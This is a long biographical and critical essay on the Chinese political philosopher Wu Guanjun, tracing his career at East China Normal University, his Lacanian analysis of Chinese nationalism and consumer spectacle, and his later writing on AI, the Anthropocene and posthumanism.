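# Wu Guanjun: a political philosopher's career and his path to writing about AI

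## Education, university posts and research roles

Wu Guanjun (吴冠军) is a Chinese political philosopher at East China Normal University (ECNU), a public university in Shanghai. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from Monash University in Australia. His early work used French psychoanalytic theory to interpret contemporary Chinese thought, and he later turned to technology, the ecological crisis and artificial intelligence. By March 2022 he was dean of ECNU's School of Politics and International Relations.

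Most of his writing is in Chinese. East China Normal University's profile *Wu Guanjun* credits him with more than 100 papers in journals on the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, which Chinese universities commonly use to decide which humanities and social science journals count. The profile describes his research as being at the intersection of technology, art, physics, politics and education.

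Few of Wu's institutional biographies are dated. The current version of each can be no older than the newest book or article it lists, and a few dated public events help establish the rest of the chronology.

### Education

ECNU's profile lists his doctorate from Monash but gives no year. His thesis was *The Great Dragon fantasy: a Lacanian (psycho)analysis of contemporary Chinese thought*. Jacques Lacan was a French psychoanalyst who reworked Freud's theory so that language, and a lack that nothing can fill, shape the human subject. Monash scanned the printed thesis and posted a record of it online in July 2021, but the degree is almost certainly much older, since Wu's book *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014) has nearly the same title and subject. He had probably finished at Monash by 2012, when he won funding from Shanghai's Pujiang programme, which is mainly for researchers who have come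 back from abroad. The year of the award and the name of his supervisor remain unknown, as the library record gives neither.

His earlier education is harder to establish. A Chinese CV on the academic website ais.cn lists a bachelor of law degree from East China University of Science and Technology, also in Shanghai. The CV is a weak source, compiled by the site from public information online, and no university page confirms the degree. In the Chinese system, the "law" category also includes political science, sociology and Marxist theory, so the degree does not show that he trained as a lawyer. The CV lists no master's degree, either because he did not take one or because the compilers may have left it out. His first book came out in Chinese in 2002, so he probably began publishing before his doctorate.

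### Posts at East China Normal University

An older East China Normal University staff page lists Wu as professor of political theory in the Department of Politics, vice president of the department's academic board and executive editor-in-chief of *ECNU Review*. The newest book on the page is from 2014, so the page probably describes his position in that year or soon after.

Wu contributed to *ECNU Review*, a university journal that publishes work in English, in 2014 and 2017. He was still its executive editor-in-chief on 30 March 2022, when the Freud Museum (2022) in London broadcast a talk by him, which suggests that he ran the journal for at least seven years. In 2018 he and Gao Ruiquan also edited four English-language collections for World Scientific, on Chinese philosophy, history and literature, contemporary China and education reform. A good part of his work in the 2010s therefore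 involved presenting Chinese scholarship to foreign readers.

By about 2019, the year of the latest items in the ais.cn CV, he had become head of the politics department and director of ECNU's Institute for Continental Political Philosophy. Continental political theory draws on modern French, German and Italian philosophy more than on the English-language analytic tradition. An analytic philosopher might ask which principles of justice free and equal people would agree to, while continental theorists more often ask how power, language or desire produced those people. Wu has translated several continental writers into Chinese. His translation of *Homo Sacer*, by the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, appeared in 2016. In 2017, he and Lan Jiang published a translation of a volume by the French philosopher Alain Badiou and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who both draw on Lacan.

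His teaching at the time was close to this work. The CV lists eight courses, including an introduction to philosophy, the theory of ideology, Continental political philosophy and Chinese political philosophy. He taught one of them, on contemporary Chinese political thought, in English at NYU Shanghai, which New York University and ECNU founded together. None of the eight has technology or AI in its title, although his stated research fields already included technopolitics and the philosophy of technology.

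Wu probably moved from head of department to dean between 2019 and early 2022. The University of Göttingen's *Guanjun Wu's brief CV* lists him as dean and cites an article from August 2021, so it dates from that month or later. The first firmly dated record of him as dean is from the Freud Museum's event in March 2022, by which time he was also a distinguished professor at both ECNU and NYU Shanghai. He was still dean at a conference in December 2023, and the ECNU profile, which cites a book from 2024, also lists him as dean. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026.

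### Titles and research grants

Some of the titles in that profile mean little outside China, and one or two are misleading in translation.

The Ministry of Education set up the national Changjiang (Yangtze River) Scholar programme in 1998 with the foundation of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, to help universities keep and recruit leading academics. Distinguished professor is its senior full-time title and one of the highest honours open to a Chinese university scholar. Wu seems to have received it fairly late. The ais.cn CV doesn't mention it, though it lists eighteen other honours, including minor ones such as a university prize for the best stage manner in a speech. The Göttingen CV calls him "Distinguished Professor", but universities also award that title themselves, so the first clear evidence is the ECNU profile of 2024 or later.

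Second-level professor is about the highest rank that a philosopher in China can normally expect to reach. Chinese universities sort full professors into four grades, with the first at the top, but in practice the first grade goes mostly to members of the national academies of sciences and engineering.

"Chief expert" might suggest an adviser to the government. In Wu's case it means that he leads a research grant. The National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of money for the humanities and social sciences, gives the title to the lead investigator of a "major project", its most prestigious class of grant. Wu's major project dates from 2018 and concerns postmodern philosophy, a loose name for late twentieth-century thought that distrusts universal accounts of reason, progress and the human subject. It followed four smaller awards, all of them in the ais.cn CV:

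| Year | Programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Pujiang programme, Shanghai | Political philosophy after post-structuralism |
| 2012 | Ministry of Education, funding for nearly finished manuscripts | The political, caught between Schmitt and Rawls |
| 2013 | Shuguang ("Dawn") scholars, Shanghai | Agamben's political thought |
| 2013 | National Social Science Fund, youth project | Contemporary radical left political philosophy |
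| 2018 | National Social Science Fund, major project | The development and recent progress of postmodern philosophy |

Post-structuralism is a French movement, dating from the 1960s, that denied that language and society have any fixed underlying structure. Carl Schmitt was a German jurist who held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. John Rawls was an American philosopher who developed the best-known modern theory of liberal justice.

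Going by their titles, all five grants were for the study of political philosophy and its recent history, not technology. The list stops at 2019 and omits grants below provincial or ministerial level, so he may have won money for AI research since. In 2018 he published his first book with artificial intelligence in its subtitle, but the large grant he won that year was for a different subject.

### The Singularity Institute and the AI governance team

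Two of Wu's posts bear directly on AI. One is head of an institute whose name varies between sources. ECNU's profile gives it as the Singularity Institute (奇点研究院), while China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars* lists him as dean of the Institute for Singularity Politics. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a colleague at the School, is its vice dean, and his biography at The New Centre gives the Chinese name as 奇点政治研究院, which includes the word for politics. The English version of East China Normal University's *Josef G. Mahoney* gives the name as the "Singularity Institute of Politics". These are probably the same institute with no settled English name, though the shorter Chinese form could also reflect a change of name or a wider remit. It is separate from the Singularity Institute in California, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of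 advanced AI.

In writing about AI, "the singularity" usually means a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that humans can no longer follow or control it. Wu's institute uses the word more broadly. In December 2023, the institute and the School held the third in a series of conferences on political science "facing the singularity". Its theme was several intersecting singularities: climate change, AI, competition between great powers and the American effort to separate its technology sector from China's.

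The meeting was about technopolitics and global governance. Technopolitics is the study of how technologies shape political order, and Wu's Göttingen CV lists it first among his research interests, ahead of biopolitics and ecopolitics. More than 30 academics and people from industry took part. Cheng Manli of Peking University argued that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and that countries slow to adopt it risk economic contraction and lost jobs. Ye Shulan of ECNU argued that no country can solve the problems of AI governance alone, but that each is racing to build up its own AI, which makes cooperation harder. Shao Yilei, who directs an institute for AI and finance at ECNU, wanted regulation to apply to technology but not to science, which she believed humans cannot control. Other topics included climate fiction, presented by a literary scholar, and whether Japan's commitment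 to hydrogen cars might still succeed.

The institute seems mainly to bring together people from different disciplines, and there is no sign that it builds or tests AI systems. The best available evidence of its work is the China Daily report, though the newspaper is state-owned and the report gives a lot of space to speakers who praised China's technological progress.

Wu's contribution was more philosophical than most. He said that AI, climate change and great-power rivalry could "fundamentally change what it means to be human or 'intelligent'". This concern is close to posthumanism, the view that humans are not the centre or measure of ethics, politics and being. Wu uses the word in the subtitle of his 2023 book on the metaverse and quantum physics. Posthumanism differs from transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings with technology such as brain implants or drugs that slow ageing.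 Transhumanists start from the human and want to improve on it, while posthumanists ask why the human should be the standard at all, when machines, animals and the Earth's climate also help to determine how people live together.

His other AI post is head of ECNU's Artificial Intelligence Governance Innovation Team. "Innovation team" is a common label in Chinese universities for a research group with its own funding or official backing. The role appears in his ECNU profile, from 2024 or later, but not in his ais.cn or Göttingen CVs, so he probably took it on after 2021. The profile does not describe the team's members or work, so it is unclear whether the team advises officials, does academic research or both.

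East China Normal University's research portal lists under Wu's name a technical AI paper that is probably not his. The paper, published in January 2025 in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, is about diagnosing faults in mechanical bearings from only a few examples. It has six authors, the last listed as "Wu, G.", and appears on the portal next to Wu's chapter on Lacan and the French theorist Guy Debord. Nothing else in his career suggests a background in engineering, and the portal has most likely merged two people with similar names.

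## Psychoanalysis and Chinese political thought

Before he turned to technology, Wu wrote mostly about how Chinese intellectuals think and talk about China. East China Normal University's older staff page lists six of his books from 2002 to 2014, five in Chinese and one in English.

### The early Chinese books

*Multiple Modernities* (2002) shares its title with a debate that was then fairly new in China. The Israeli sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt and others had argued that Europe's modernity is only one of several. Chinese-language scholars disagreed about this, as the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* noted in *編後語* ("Editors' note"). Jin Guantao and Liu Qingfeng thought China, at least, had its own modernity, while Liu Xiaofeng held that the only modernity is liberal democracy.

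In *世俗社會的宗教神經* (2002) ("The Religious Nerves of Secular Society"), Wu and the Shanghai historian Xu Jilin also discussed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They asked whether the attacks were a clash between civilisations or between civilisation and barbarism, and how they related to modernity. They pointed out that Osama bin Laden and George W. Bush had both used the language of holy war to justify killing. Xu is also one of the thinkers whose language Wu analyses in his 2014 book.

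The subjects of the next four books are less certain, and these descriptions go mainly by the titles:

- *The Perverse Core of Reality* (2006) echoes the subtitle of a book on Christianity by Žižek and is probably about the hidden desires that keep ordinary social life going.
- *The Hauntology of Love and Death* (2008) borrows Jacques Derrida's word for the way in which the dead and the absent still affect the present.
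- *The Philosophy of Living Together* (2011) is apparently a work of political philosophy on how people can share a society.
- *The Eleventh Thesis* (2014) alludes to Karl Marx's remark that philosophers have only interpreted the world, when the point is to change it.

### Lack and fantasy

Lacan's account of the self begins with what he called the mirror stage, when a baby who cannot yet control its body sees a complete figure in the mirror and takes that image to be itself. The sense of being one person therefore comes from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Lacan (1901—1981)* gives the example of an infant who says "I hit him!" when the other child did the hitting.

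Then the child learns to speak, and has to express what it wants in words that other people made. The words never fully express it, and Lacan called this gap lack. Money or love cannot fill the gap, because it comes from using language, not from missing any particular thing. People look for an answer in what Lacan called the big Other, the whole order of language, law and custom that seems to define who they are. But the big Other is also incomplete and contains no final answer.

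Chen Jian (陈剑), in *无意识的圈套与解套* ("The Traps of the Unconscious and How to Undo Them"), explains that for Lacan fantasy is both a defence against the lack in the Other and a person's answer to the riddle of what the Other wants. Fantasy in this sense shapes what a person will want, whereas an ordinary daydream is about getting something the person already wants.

Žižek applied the idea to politics. In his view, every society has conflicts it cannot resolve, and an ideology hides them behind a picture of a harmonious whole, often with some enemy to blame for spoiling it. Correcting people's factual errors is not enough, because the picture also gives them something to desire and enjoy. They have to "traverse" the fantasy, which means accepting that the harmonious whole never existed. By 2007 this use of Lacan was common enough for a book, *The Lacanian Left*, to treat it as an emerging field.

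### *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014)

In his one book in English from this period, Wu applies these ideas to Chinese thought after Mao. He examines how leading Chinese thinkers understood the country's rise and why so many were eager to revive classical ideas and identify the "essential characteristics" of Chinese thought. He attributes their enthusiasm to a hidden psychological mechanism.

In the book's introduction, *The Fantasmatic Narrative of Contemporary Chinese Thought*, Wu writes that after 1978 academics and independent scholars took over from the Party leadership in guiding social and political thought, and regained a critical independence they had lacked under Mao. He describes a fantasy that these relatively free thinkers came to share, and does not accuse them of repeating propaganda.

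The first chapter of *The Great Dragon Fantasy* begins with the pop song "Descendants of the Dragon", which Hou Dejian wrote in Taiwan in the late 1970s, a few years before he moved to the mainland. The song is about a great people whom foreign guns humiliated "one hundred years ago", and it ends with a plea to the dragon to rub and open its eyes. Students sang it in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The government expelled Hou for taking part in the protests, but it did not ban the song, which is still popular at official celebrations.

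Wu hears in the song a longing for a Chinese identity "imagined as whole and consistent". In Lacan's terms, the lack is the feeling that China is not fully itself in a world that the West dominates, and the fantasy is of an eternal China that only has to wake up. Protesters and officials, who agreed on little else, sang the same words, which supports his reading. Under the emperors, the dragon stood for the ruler, and using it for anyone else was treason. Writers began to use it for China as a civilisation only in the early Republican era, after the last dynasty fell in 1912.

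He then finds the same image in debates about enlightenment. The nineteenth-century official Wei Yuan had told the Chinese to "open their eyes to see the world". In the 1980s, the New Enlightenment movement sought to modernise China and looked back to the May Fourth movement of the early twentieth century. Its intellectuals wrote constantly of awakening and of seeing with new eyes, and two of its leading figures, Xu Youyu and Liu Zaifu, were still using such phrases in 2006. Wu concludes that Chinese writers have often treated enlightenment as "seeing clearly", and asks why the Chinese people should need to do this. The metaphor implies that the dragon is already complete in every other way, since it only has to open its eyes.

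The middle chapters cover the movement's break-up. Xu Jilin had described the 1980s as a time of "homogeneity of attitude" among intellectuals, followed after 1989 by "divergence". Liberals still wanted China to modernise along broadly Western lines, while the New Left doubted that Western capitalist modernity was the right goal. Wu calls the two camps "discursive enemies" and describes the arrival of postmodernism as "traumatic". In Lacanian writing, a trauma is something a person cannot fit into their existing story, and postmodern thinkers were attacking the ideas of universal reason and progress that the New Enlightenment had relied on.

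A chapter on the new nationalism refers to its "obscene core". Žižek uses "obscene" for the unacknowledged enjoyment that an ideology depends on. In nationalism, this might be the pleasure of resentment beneath the official talk of dignity.

Wu discusses civilisation most clearly in a later essay, *Narrating a Fantasmatic Unity* (2016), which is about Gan Yang. He considers Gan the most influential of the writers who have promoted China's "civilizational subjectivity" since the early 2000s. This is roughly the idea that China should think and act as a civilisation in its own right. Gan's slogan is the "fusion of three traditions": Confucianism, Mao's egalitarianism and Deng Xiaoping's market reforms. These are hard to reconcile because Mao's followers attacked Confucius and Deng undid much of Mao's economy. Wu calls Gan's vision "sharply inconsistent" and argues that a fantasy of China's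 civilisational unity and glory holds it together. He calls this the "Great Dragon fantasy".

The book closes with a chapter called "Traversing the Fantasy", in place of a conclusion. If Wu means the phrase as Lacan and Žižek do, Chinese thinkers would have to stop looking for a truer account of what China essentially is, and he is not offering one himself.

He often reused this material. His CV from the University of Göttingen lists at least five English-language essays from 2014 to 2016 on enlightenment, Chineseness, nationalism, civilisation or modern Chinese intellectuals. All but one have Lacan or psychoanalysis in the title.

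### "The Rivalry of Spectacle" (2020)

In *The Rivalry of Spectacle* (2020), Wu turned from writing about intellectuals to writing about shoppers and celebrities. The essay appeared in *Critical Inquiry*, an American journal of literary and cultural theory and the most prestigious journal to have published his essays in English. It starts from *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967), a short book of numbered theses by the French Marxist Guy Debord.

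Debord argued that under modern capitalism people relate to one another through images. Social life had already shifted from being to having, and was now shifting from having to appearing. He used "spectacle" to mean a way of organising society in which people watch a life they no longer direct. As Tom Bunyard (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Guy Debord's The Society of the Spectacle*, readers often take the term too narrowly, to mean only screens, shopfronts and entertainment. Critics of Debord's time, including Michel Foucault, thought he had made the spectacle up. Wu replies that it was plainly visible in the China of the 2010s.

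The first of the four pieces of evidence in his abstract is Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, which he calls a "desire-creating machine". He does not specify there which ideas come from Lacan, but this one is close to Lacan's thinking. If nothing can fill the lack, each purchase disappoints and the shopper moves on to the next, so a business that keeps offering new objects need never run out of customers.

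The next topic is the "beautifying operation" and its effects on sexual relationships. Wu had already discussed this in a public lecture at a Shanghai café, which Andy Boreham described in Shine's *Perils of turning into the society of the spectacle*. Wu said that people on dating apps edit their photographs with programs such as Meitu and turn their bodies into goods for others to "buy". This resembles the mirror stage, except that users can edit the image they see of themselves.

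Wu next discusses celebrity culture, and then the power of spectacles to distort reality. He argues that people learn a view of the world from images of consumption, and that this view becomes a kind of objective force once enough people trust it blindly. He cites the popular slogan "Beauty is justice!" as a sign that spectacle has become the supreme value.

The "rivalry" of the title probably comes from the comparison that follows, with the Maoist spectacles of the 1960s. Debord distinguished a concentrated spectacle, built around a dictator, from the diffuse spectacle of consumer goods. Wu argues that the diffuse kind has taken over the social ground that the Party needs for spreading socialist values. This helps to explain the official campaigns against entertainment in the years before the essay as attempts to win back public attention from shopping and celebrities. It is the most useful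 idea in the essay, because those campaigns might otherwise look like prudishness.

His conclusion that the spectacle has "effectively depoliticized" China goes further than the evidence. *Fooling the World or Fooling Itself*, another study of China as a spectacular society, focuses on the image of a peaceful and harmonious country that the state projects, for instance through the Olympics. It also describes social, ecological and cultural activists who challenge the authorities despite surveillance and a policed internet, so the population is not wholly depoliticised.

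It is also unclear how much of the argument is specific to China. In *Introduction: Sinopsychoanalysis*, Matt ffytche, a historian of psychoanalysis at the University of Essex, quotes Wu's description of a "fanatic craze of consumerism" and asks whether such accounts are not "accounts of the West as well". Much of the material on shopping and beauty would fit Seoul or Los Angeles, though the contest with an older, Maoist spectacle would not.

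Wu knew that Lacan and Debord do not fit together perfectly. He had titled an earlier essay on their theories of the image *Debord contra Lacan*. In *Lacan com Debord*, the Brazilian writer Marco Antonio Coutinho Jorge (2025) also finds that they agree on some points and disagree on others. One likely difference is that Debord hoped a revolution would end the spectacle, while Lacan thought no social change could end the subject's lack.

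### Lacan and the Chinese classics

In *From the Castrated Subject to the Human Way* (2021), Wu applied Lacan's psychoanalysis to ancient Chinese thought. "Castration" is Lacan's term for the loss that everyone accepts on entering language and law. ffytche, who edited the journal issue with Dagmar Herzog, writes that Wu treats the sages Confucius, Mencius and Laozi as patients "on the Lacanian couch", and that this settles some very old arguments. He adds that Wu shows how much support Lacan drew from the Chinese classics.

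Lacan studied the *Mencius* and the *Daodejing*, the Daoist classic also known as the *Laozi*, between 1969 and 1973, according to the Freud Museum's notice for Wu's 2022 talk. Guo Jian, in *In Search of an Unconscious*, describes him working with the sinologist François Cheng on section 42 of the *Laozi*, in which the Dao begets one, one begets two and two begets three. Lacan hoped that Chinese philosophy would help him map his three-part division of the psyche into the real, the symbolic and the imaginary. Scholars often dismiss his reading of Mencius as a mistake. Wu disagrees, and uses the physics term "entanglement" for the tie between psychoanalysis and Chinese thought.

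This is a little inconsistent with *The Great Dragon Fantasy*, in which Wu treated the revival of classical ideas as a symptom. He could answer that he reads the classics for what they leave unsaid, not for an essence to be proud of. But ffytche's summary also describes him as exposing the latent side of "the Chinese unconscious". If that is Wu's own view, he has brought back the idea of a single national mind, which he warned against in 2014.

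### Reviews and the problem of evidence

*The Great Dragon Fantasy* received at least one long academic review, Xu Zhichang's eight-page *WU Guanjun, The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2016) in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*. The review came from fairly close to Wu, as Xu was at Monash, where Wu had taken his doctorate, and the same issue carried Wu's essay on Gan Yang. Other scholars have made limited use of the spectacle essay. Its entry on ECNU's research portal, *The rivalry of spectacle*, shows eight citations in the academic database Scopus.

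The main objection to this kind of work is that it is very hard to check. In a clinic, a patient can reject an interpretation or remember something new because of it, and the analyst has to respond. Gan Yang was never Wu's patient, and if he denied having the fantasy, a Lacanian could treat the denial as another defence.

Some of Wu's claims can be checked. Historians can establish when the dragon came to stand for the nation, and anyone with a large enough set of texts can count metaphors of sight. But a comparison with Europe might not support his argument. "Enlightenment" is itself a metaphor of light, in French and German as well as English, and Europeans used it without any national humiliation to explain. Chinese thinkers might also revive the classics for simpler reasons, such as pride in the country's growth or official encouragement.

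In the essay on Gan, Wu's answer, as far as he gives one, is that psychoanalysis goes deeper than textual analysis and is more fruitful. The best argument for this is that psychoanalysis might explain why an inconsistent doctrine still persuades people. This is reasonable, but writers also contradict themselves for ordinary reasons, such as to please several audiences at once. Wu would need an example that the fantasy explains and these reasons do not.

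Octavian-Ionuț Ojog (2025), in *When The Far-Right Reads Lacan*, examines how the Russian thinker Aleksandr Dugin uses Lacan to support nationalist and illiberal politics. Since nationalists can also use Lacan's theory, Wu's criticism of nationalism has to rest partly on his own political judgement.

The café lecture was a small test of the method. Wu said that live-streaming hosts have no particular talent and attract viewers only by their looks. Boreham objected that, in his experience, streamers were ordinary people doing dull things such as eating, talking and shopping. According to Shine, Wu admitted that most hosts have no particular talent, and Boreham wondered whether viewers were tired of polish. Wu could have replied that for Debord a stranger's dinner on a screen is as much a spectacle as a film star. But if glamorous and dull content both count as evidence for the spectacle, it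 is hard to think of anything on a screen that would count against it.

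## From political theory to AI and the posthuman

East China Normal University's older staff page lists no books by Wu with technology in the title, but by 2017 he was writing about artificial intelligence. Shortly before that, he published a translation of a book about people the law no longer protects.

### *Homo Sacer* and bare life

Agamben published *Homo Sacer* in Italian in 1995, and Wu's Chinese version came out in 2016. The title is a term from early Roman law for a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder but nobody could sacrifice to the gods. He was outside both human and religious law. Agamben calls this condition bare life, meaning human life stripped of political standing and exposed to sovereign power.

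Agamben takes from Schmitt the idea that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law in an emergency. People who lose the law's protection in this way remain under the power of the state, which can now do what it likes with them. His main example is the Nazi camps, whose prisoners had no legal standing left. Agamben thinks every modern state keeps this power in reserve. Critics object that he blurs the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship.

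In this argument, whether someone is treated as human depends on a political decision rather than on biology, though the argument doesn't involve machines. In *The Open* (2002), Agamben asked the same question about the line between humans and animals. He used the term "anthropological machine" for the ways European thinkers have defined the human by excluding something, such as apes or slaves. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century naturalist Linnaeus, who found no clear physical feature that separates humans from apes and wrote "know thyself" in place of a description.

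Any test of what counts as human will exclude some humans, as a test of reason excludes infants, and may admit some machines. Having translated Agamben, Wu already had a question to ask about AI: who decides what counts as human, and what happens to those left out?

It is less clear how far Wu followed this route. His main early paper on AI, from 2019, cites only one work by Agamben, *The Fire and the Tale*, a collection of essays largely about literature. Most of the paper's theory comes from other sources.

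### The first writing on AI, 2017 to 2019

Wu's earliest known article on AI is a four-page piece from October 2017, 人工智能与未来社会：三个反思 ("AI and Future Society: Three Reflections"). That May, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, and in July the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Wu's first book with AI in its subtitle followed in 2018. He also continued to work on psychoanalysis, publishing two papers that year on what it can contribute to political philosophy.

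Wu's argument is easiest to follow in *The Posthuman Condition and Chinese Educational Practice* (2019), which tries to explain why Chinese parents and children are so anxious about education. His references include a news story about Shanghai mothers who shout over homework, studies of suicide among secondary school pupils, and a call by Han Zheng, then the city's Party secretary, to regulate private tutoring. Wu sees AI as the deepest cause. Families treat schooling as an investment that pays off when the child finds a good job, and AI is rapidly making that investment riskier because nobody knows which jobs will still exist.

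Wu thinks education may either end or become lifelong. It would end, presumably, because there is little point in spending fifteen years learning skills that a machine will have by graduation. By lifelong education he means more than evening classes for adults, and he wants two changes in how people understand learning.

The first is to replace a linear picture of education with a network. In the linear picture, a child moves from one stage to the next and gradually acquires an accurate mental copy of the world. Wu takes the idea of a network from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped develop. For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it has intentions. A speed bump is an actor, since it slows cars down as a police officer would. In a classroom, the textbook, the exam timetable and the software would all be actors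 alongside the teacher. The paper's references include four books by Latour, more than by any other author.

Wu's second change would replace one-way instruction from adults to children with "intra-action" among everyone and everything involved, including non-humans. The American physicist and philosopher Karen Barad coined the word to mean that things become what they are through their relations, whereas "interaction" suggests that they are already finished before they affect each other. On this view, when a pupil writes with a language model, the way the pupil thinks partly takes shape in the exchange. Wu then asks whether education is only a humanist enterprise, and ends by rereading Chinese educational thought from before 221 BC through the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who described the world as a process of becoming with no fixed essences.

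The claim about causes is the weak point. Wu's own references include a 2009 study of anxiety among secondary school pupils and two 2010 studies of the financial risks of higher education, all from a time when AI threatened hardly anyone's career. Competition for places at good universities is a simpler explanation for much of the anxiety. The government seems to have agreed, since in 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

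The paper has held up better as a forecast. The news reports Wu cited in 2019 were about a program that wrote earthquake bulletins and Foxconn replacing factory workers with robots. Language models are now used in programming, translation and office work, the kinds of jobs Chinese families were paying tutors to prepare their children for. So the risk to the "investment" is much more plausible now than when he described it.

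His remedy raises a problem of responsibility. Even if software and pupils are both actors, someone has to answer for a bad essay or a biased mark. Latour's definition of an actor does not settle who that is, because it covers anything that has effects, whether or not it can be blamed for them.

### The Anthropocene and Chinese technopolitics, 2021 to 2022

In *Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene* (2021), Wu placed AI within the larger subject of the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity changes the Earth as a whole. Geologists voted in 2024 against making it an official unit of geological time, but scholars in the humanities still use the term widely.

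In physics, a singularity is a point at which the known equations stop working, as at the centre of a black hole. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity in his best-known book on AI, *The Singularity Is Near*. Wu's title uses the verb 陷入, which is closer in meaning to sinking into a bog or getting caught in a trap. The title therefore suggests a crisis that has already started, that people did not choose, and that involves the climate as much as computers. The Commercial Press, one of China's oldest academic publishers, published a second edition of Wu's book in 2023.

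Two papers from the same period show the politics more clearly. East China Normal University describes the first, "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics" (2021), as an analysis of China's "unique civilizational character" in its ecological politics "facing Gaia". The university defines Gaia as the Earth's whole ecosystem. The British scientist James Lovelock had used the name, which belongs to the Greek earth goddess, for his idea that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth. Wu had cited Latour heavily two years earlier, so the phrase probably alludes to Latour's book *Facing Gaia*, in which the Earth is no longer just the background to politics because it now reacts to what people do.

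The reference to China's civilisational character is surprising from a critic of Gan Yang. Wu may have meant something more modest in 2021, for instance that the Chinese state responds to ecological danger in a distinctive way. The wording also comes from a university profile, and universities often present their scholars' work in patriotic terms. But if the summary is fair, Wu was by then making the kind of claim about China that he had once treated as a symptom.

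The second paper is "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene" (2022). All three terms are names for the same upheaval, and they differ over who or what is responsible:

| Term | Main cause of the upheaval | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocene | Humanity as a whole | Humanity has to act together |
| Capitalocene | Capitalism, with its need for cheap labour and nature | Some groups gain from the damage and will resist change |
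| Technocene | Technology and the systems built around it | Politics has to deal with technology directly |

"Capitalocene" began as a criticism of "Anthropocene". Its supporters point out that a subsistence farmer and an oil company have not changed the climate to the same extent, so it is misleading to blame "humans". "Technocene" is the closest of the three terms to Wu's own field, technopolitics.

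In his paper, Wu asks whether humans can cooperate globally as bearers of one civilisation while the ecological order breaks down. The answer depends partly on whether the term chosen for this breakdown attributes it to humanity in general or to capitalism. If humanity in general is the cause, a shared interest in survival might be enough. If the cause is capitalism, countries and classes have opposed interests, which appeals to a common civilisation may hide. AI presents a similar difficulty because every country would benefit from some common limits, but each has a reason to keep building.

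### The metaverse and quantum physics, 2023

*From Metaverses to Quantum Realities* (2023) is subtitled *Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology*. Ontology is the study of what exists, and a political ontology is an account of which beings a political order recognises and what it takes them to be. The University of Göttingen's CV for Wu, from 2021 or soon after, already listed political ontology among his interests, so he did not take it up only because the metaverse was fashionable.

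In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised a shared virtual world that people would enter instead of looking at a screen. Hu Yong (2023), in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, Posthumans and the Possible Alienation of Humans"), compares this project with billionaires' plans to settle Mars. Hu, who teaches journalism at Peking University, sees both as attempts to escape reality and as fantasies of power. Following the political thinker Hannah Arendt, he fears that people who live in entirely artificial surroundings will lose touch with the Earth and be treated as things.

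Hu assumes there is an ordinary reality to escape from. The second half of Wu's title suggests that he questions this, probably drawing on Barad, whose book on quantum physics he had already cited in 2019. Barad starts from a well-known experiment in which electrons sent through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would. If the experimenter adds a device that records which slit each electron passes through, the stripes disappear and the electrons behave like particles. Following the physicist Niels Bohr, Barad concludes that it makes no sense to ask what the electron was really like apart from any measuring arrangement.

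The argument becomes political when it is applied to the "human". If things have no fixed properties before they enter into relations, then "human" is also a product of particular arrangements, such as laws, schools and machines, and different arrangements would produce something different. Virtual worlds would be another such arrangement, with no more basic reality behind them. This is the most likely line of argument from the metaverse to posthumanism. It resembles Agamben's point that a decision determines which lives count.

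The physics supports the political conclusion less than it seems to. Large objects are constantly in contact with air, light and heat, which very quickly destroys the effects seen with single electrons, so a voter or a chatbot does not remain in two states at once until somebody looks. A defender of Barad could reply that the experiment teaches a general lesson about relations, not a literal description of society. That is reasonable, but then quantum mechanics is only an illustration, and the political conclusion needs its own arguments.

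The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang took the opposite view in 2022, writing that the metaverse will change life but cannot change ontology. Public interest had moved on by the time Wu's book appeared, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### ChatGPT and *See You Again, Sapiens*, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT made talk of the posthuman much more common in China. One example is *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Posthuman Civilisation and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question") (Wang, 2023), by Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Wang argued that human civilisation has so far rested on natural language and the brain of *Homo sapiens*, and that a machine which handles natural language could change civilisation's basic logic. He listed the objections of the time, which were that ChatGPT was opaque, could not reflect or criticise, and often made things up. He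 also imagined what it might do with internet access, which soon became a standard feature. His main worry was that humans might be building something that would end their dominance.

Wu's December 2023 conference remark about what it means to be human belongs to the same period. Wang asks who will sit on the throne, but posthumanists would put the question differently because they doubt that there should be a throne.

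*See You Again, Sapiens: Techno-Politics and the Posthuman Condition* came out in 2024. Its Chinese title, 再见，智人, is a pun, because 再见 is the everyday word for "goodbye" but its two characters literally mean "see again". Linnaeus named the species *sapiens*, "wise", but wisdom seems a less secure way to define humans once machines can reason and write. The title can therefore mean that this definition of the human is finished, or that people should take another look at themselves now that wisdom no longer sets them apart. The official English title is closer to the second meaning, which fits posthumanism better because posthumanists do not expect humans to vanish.

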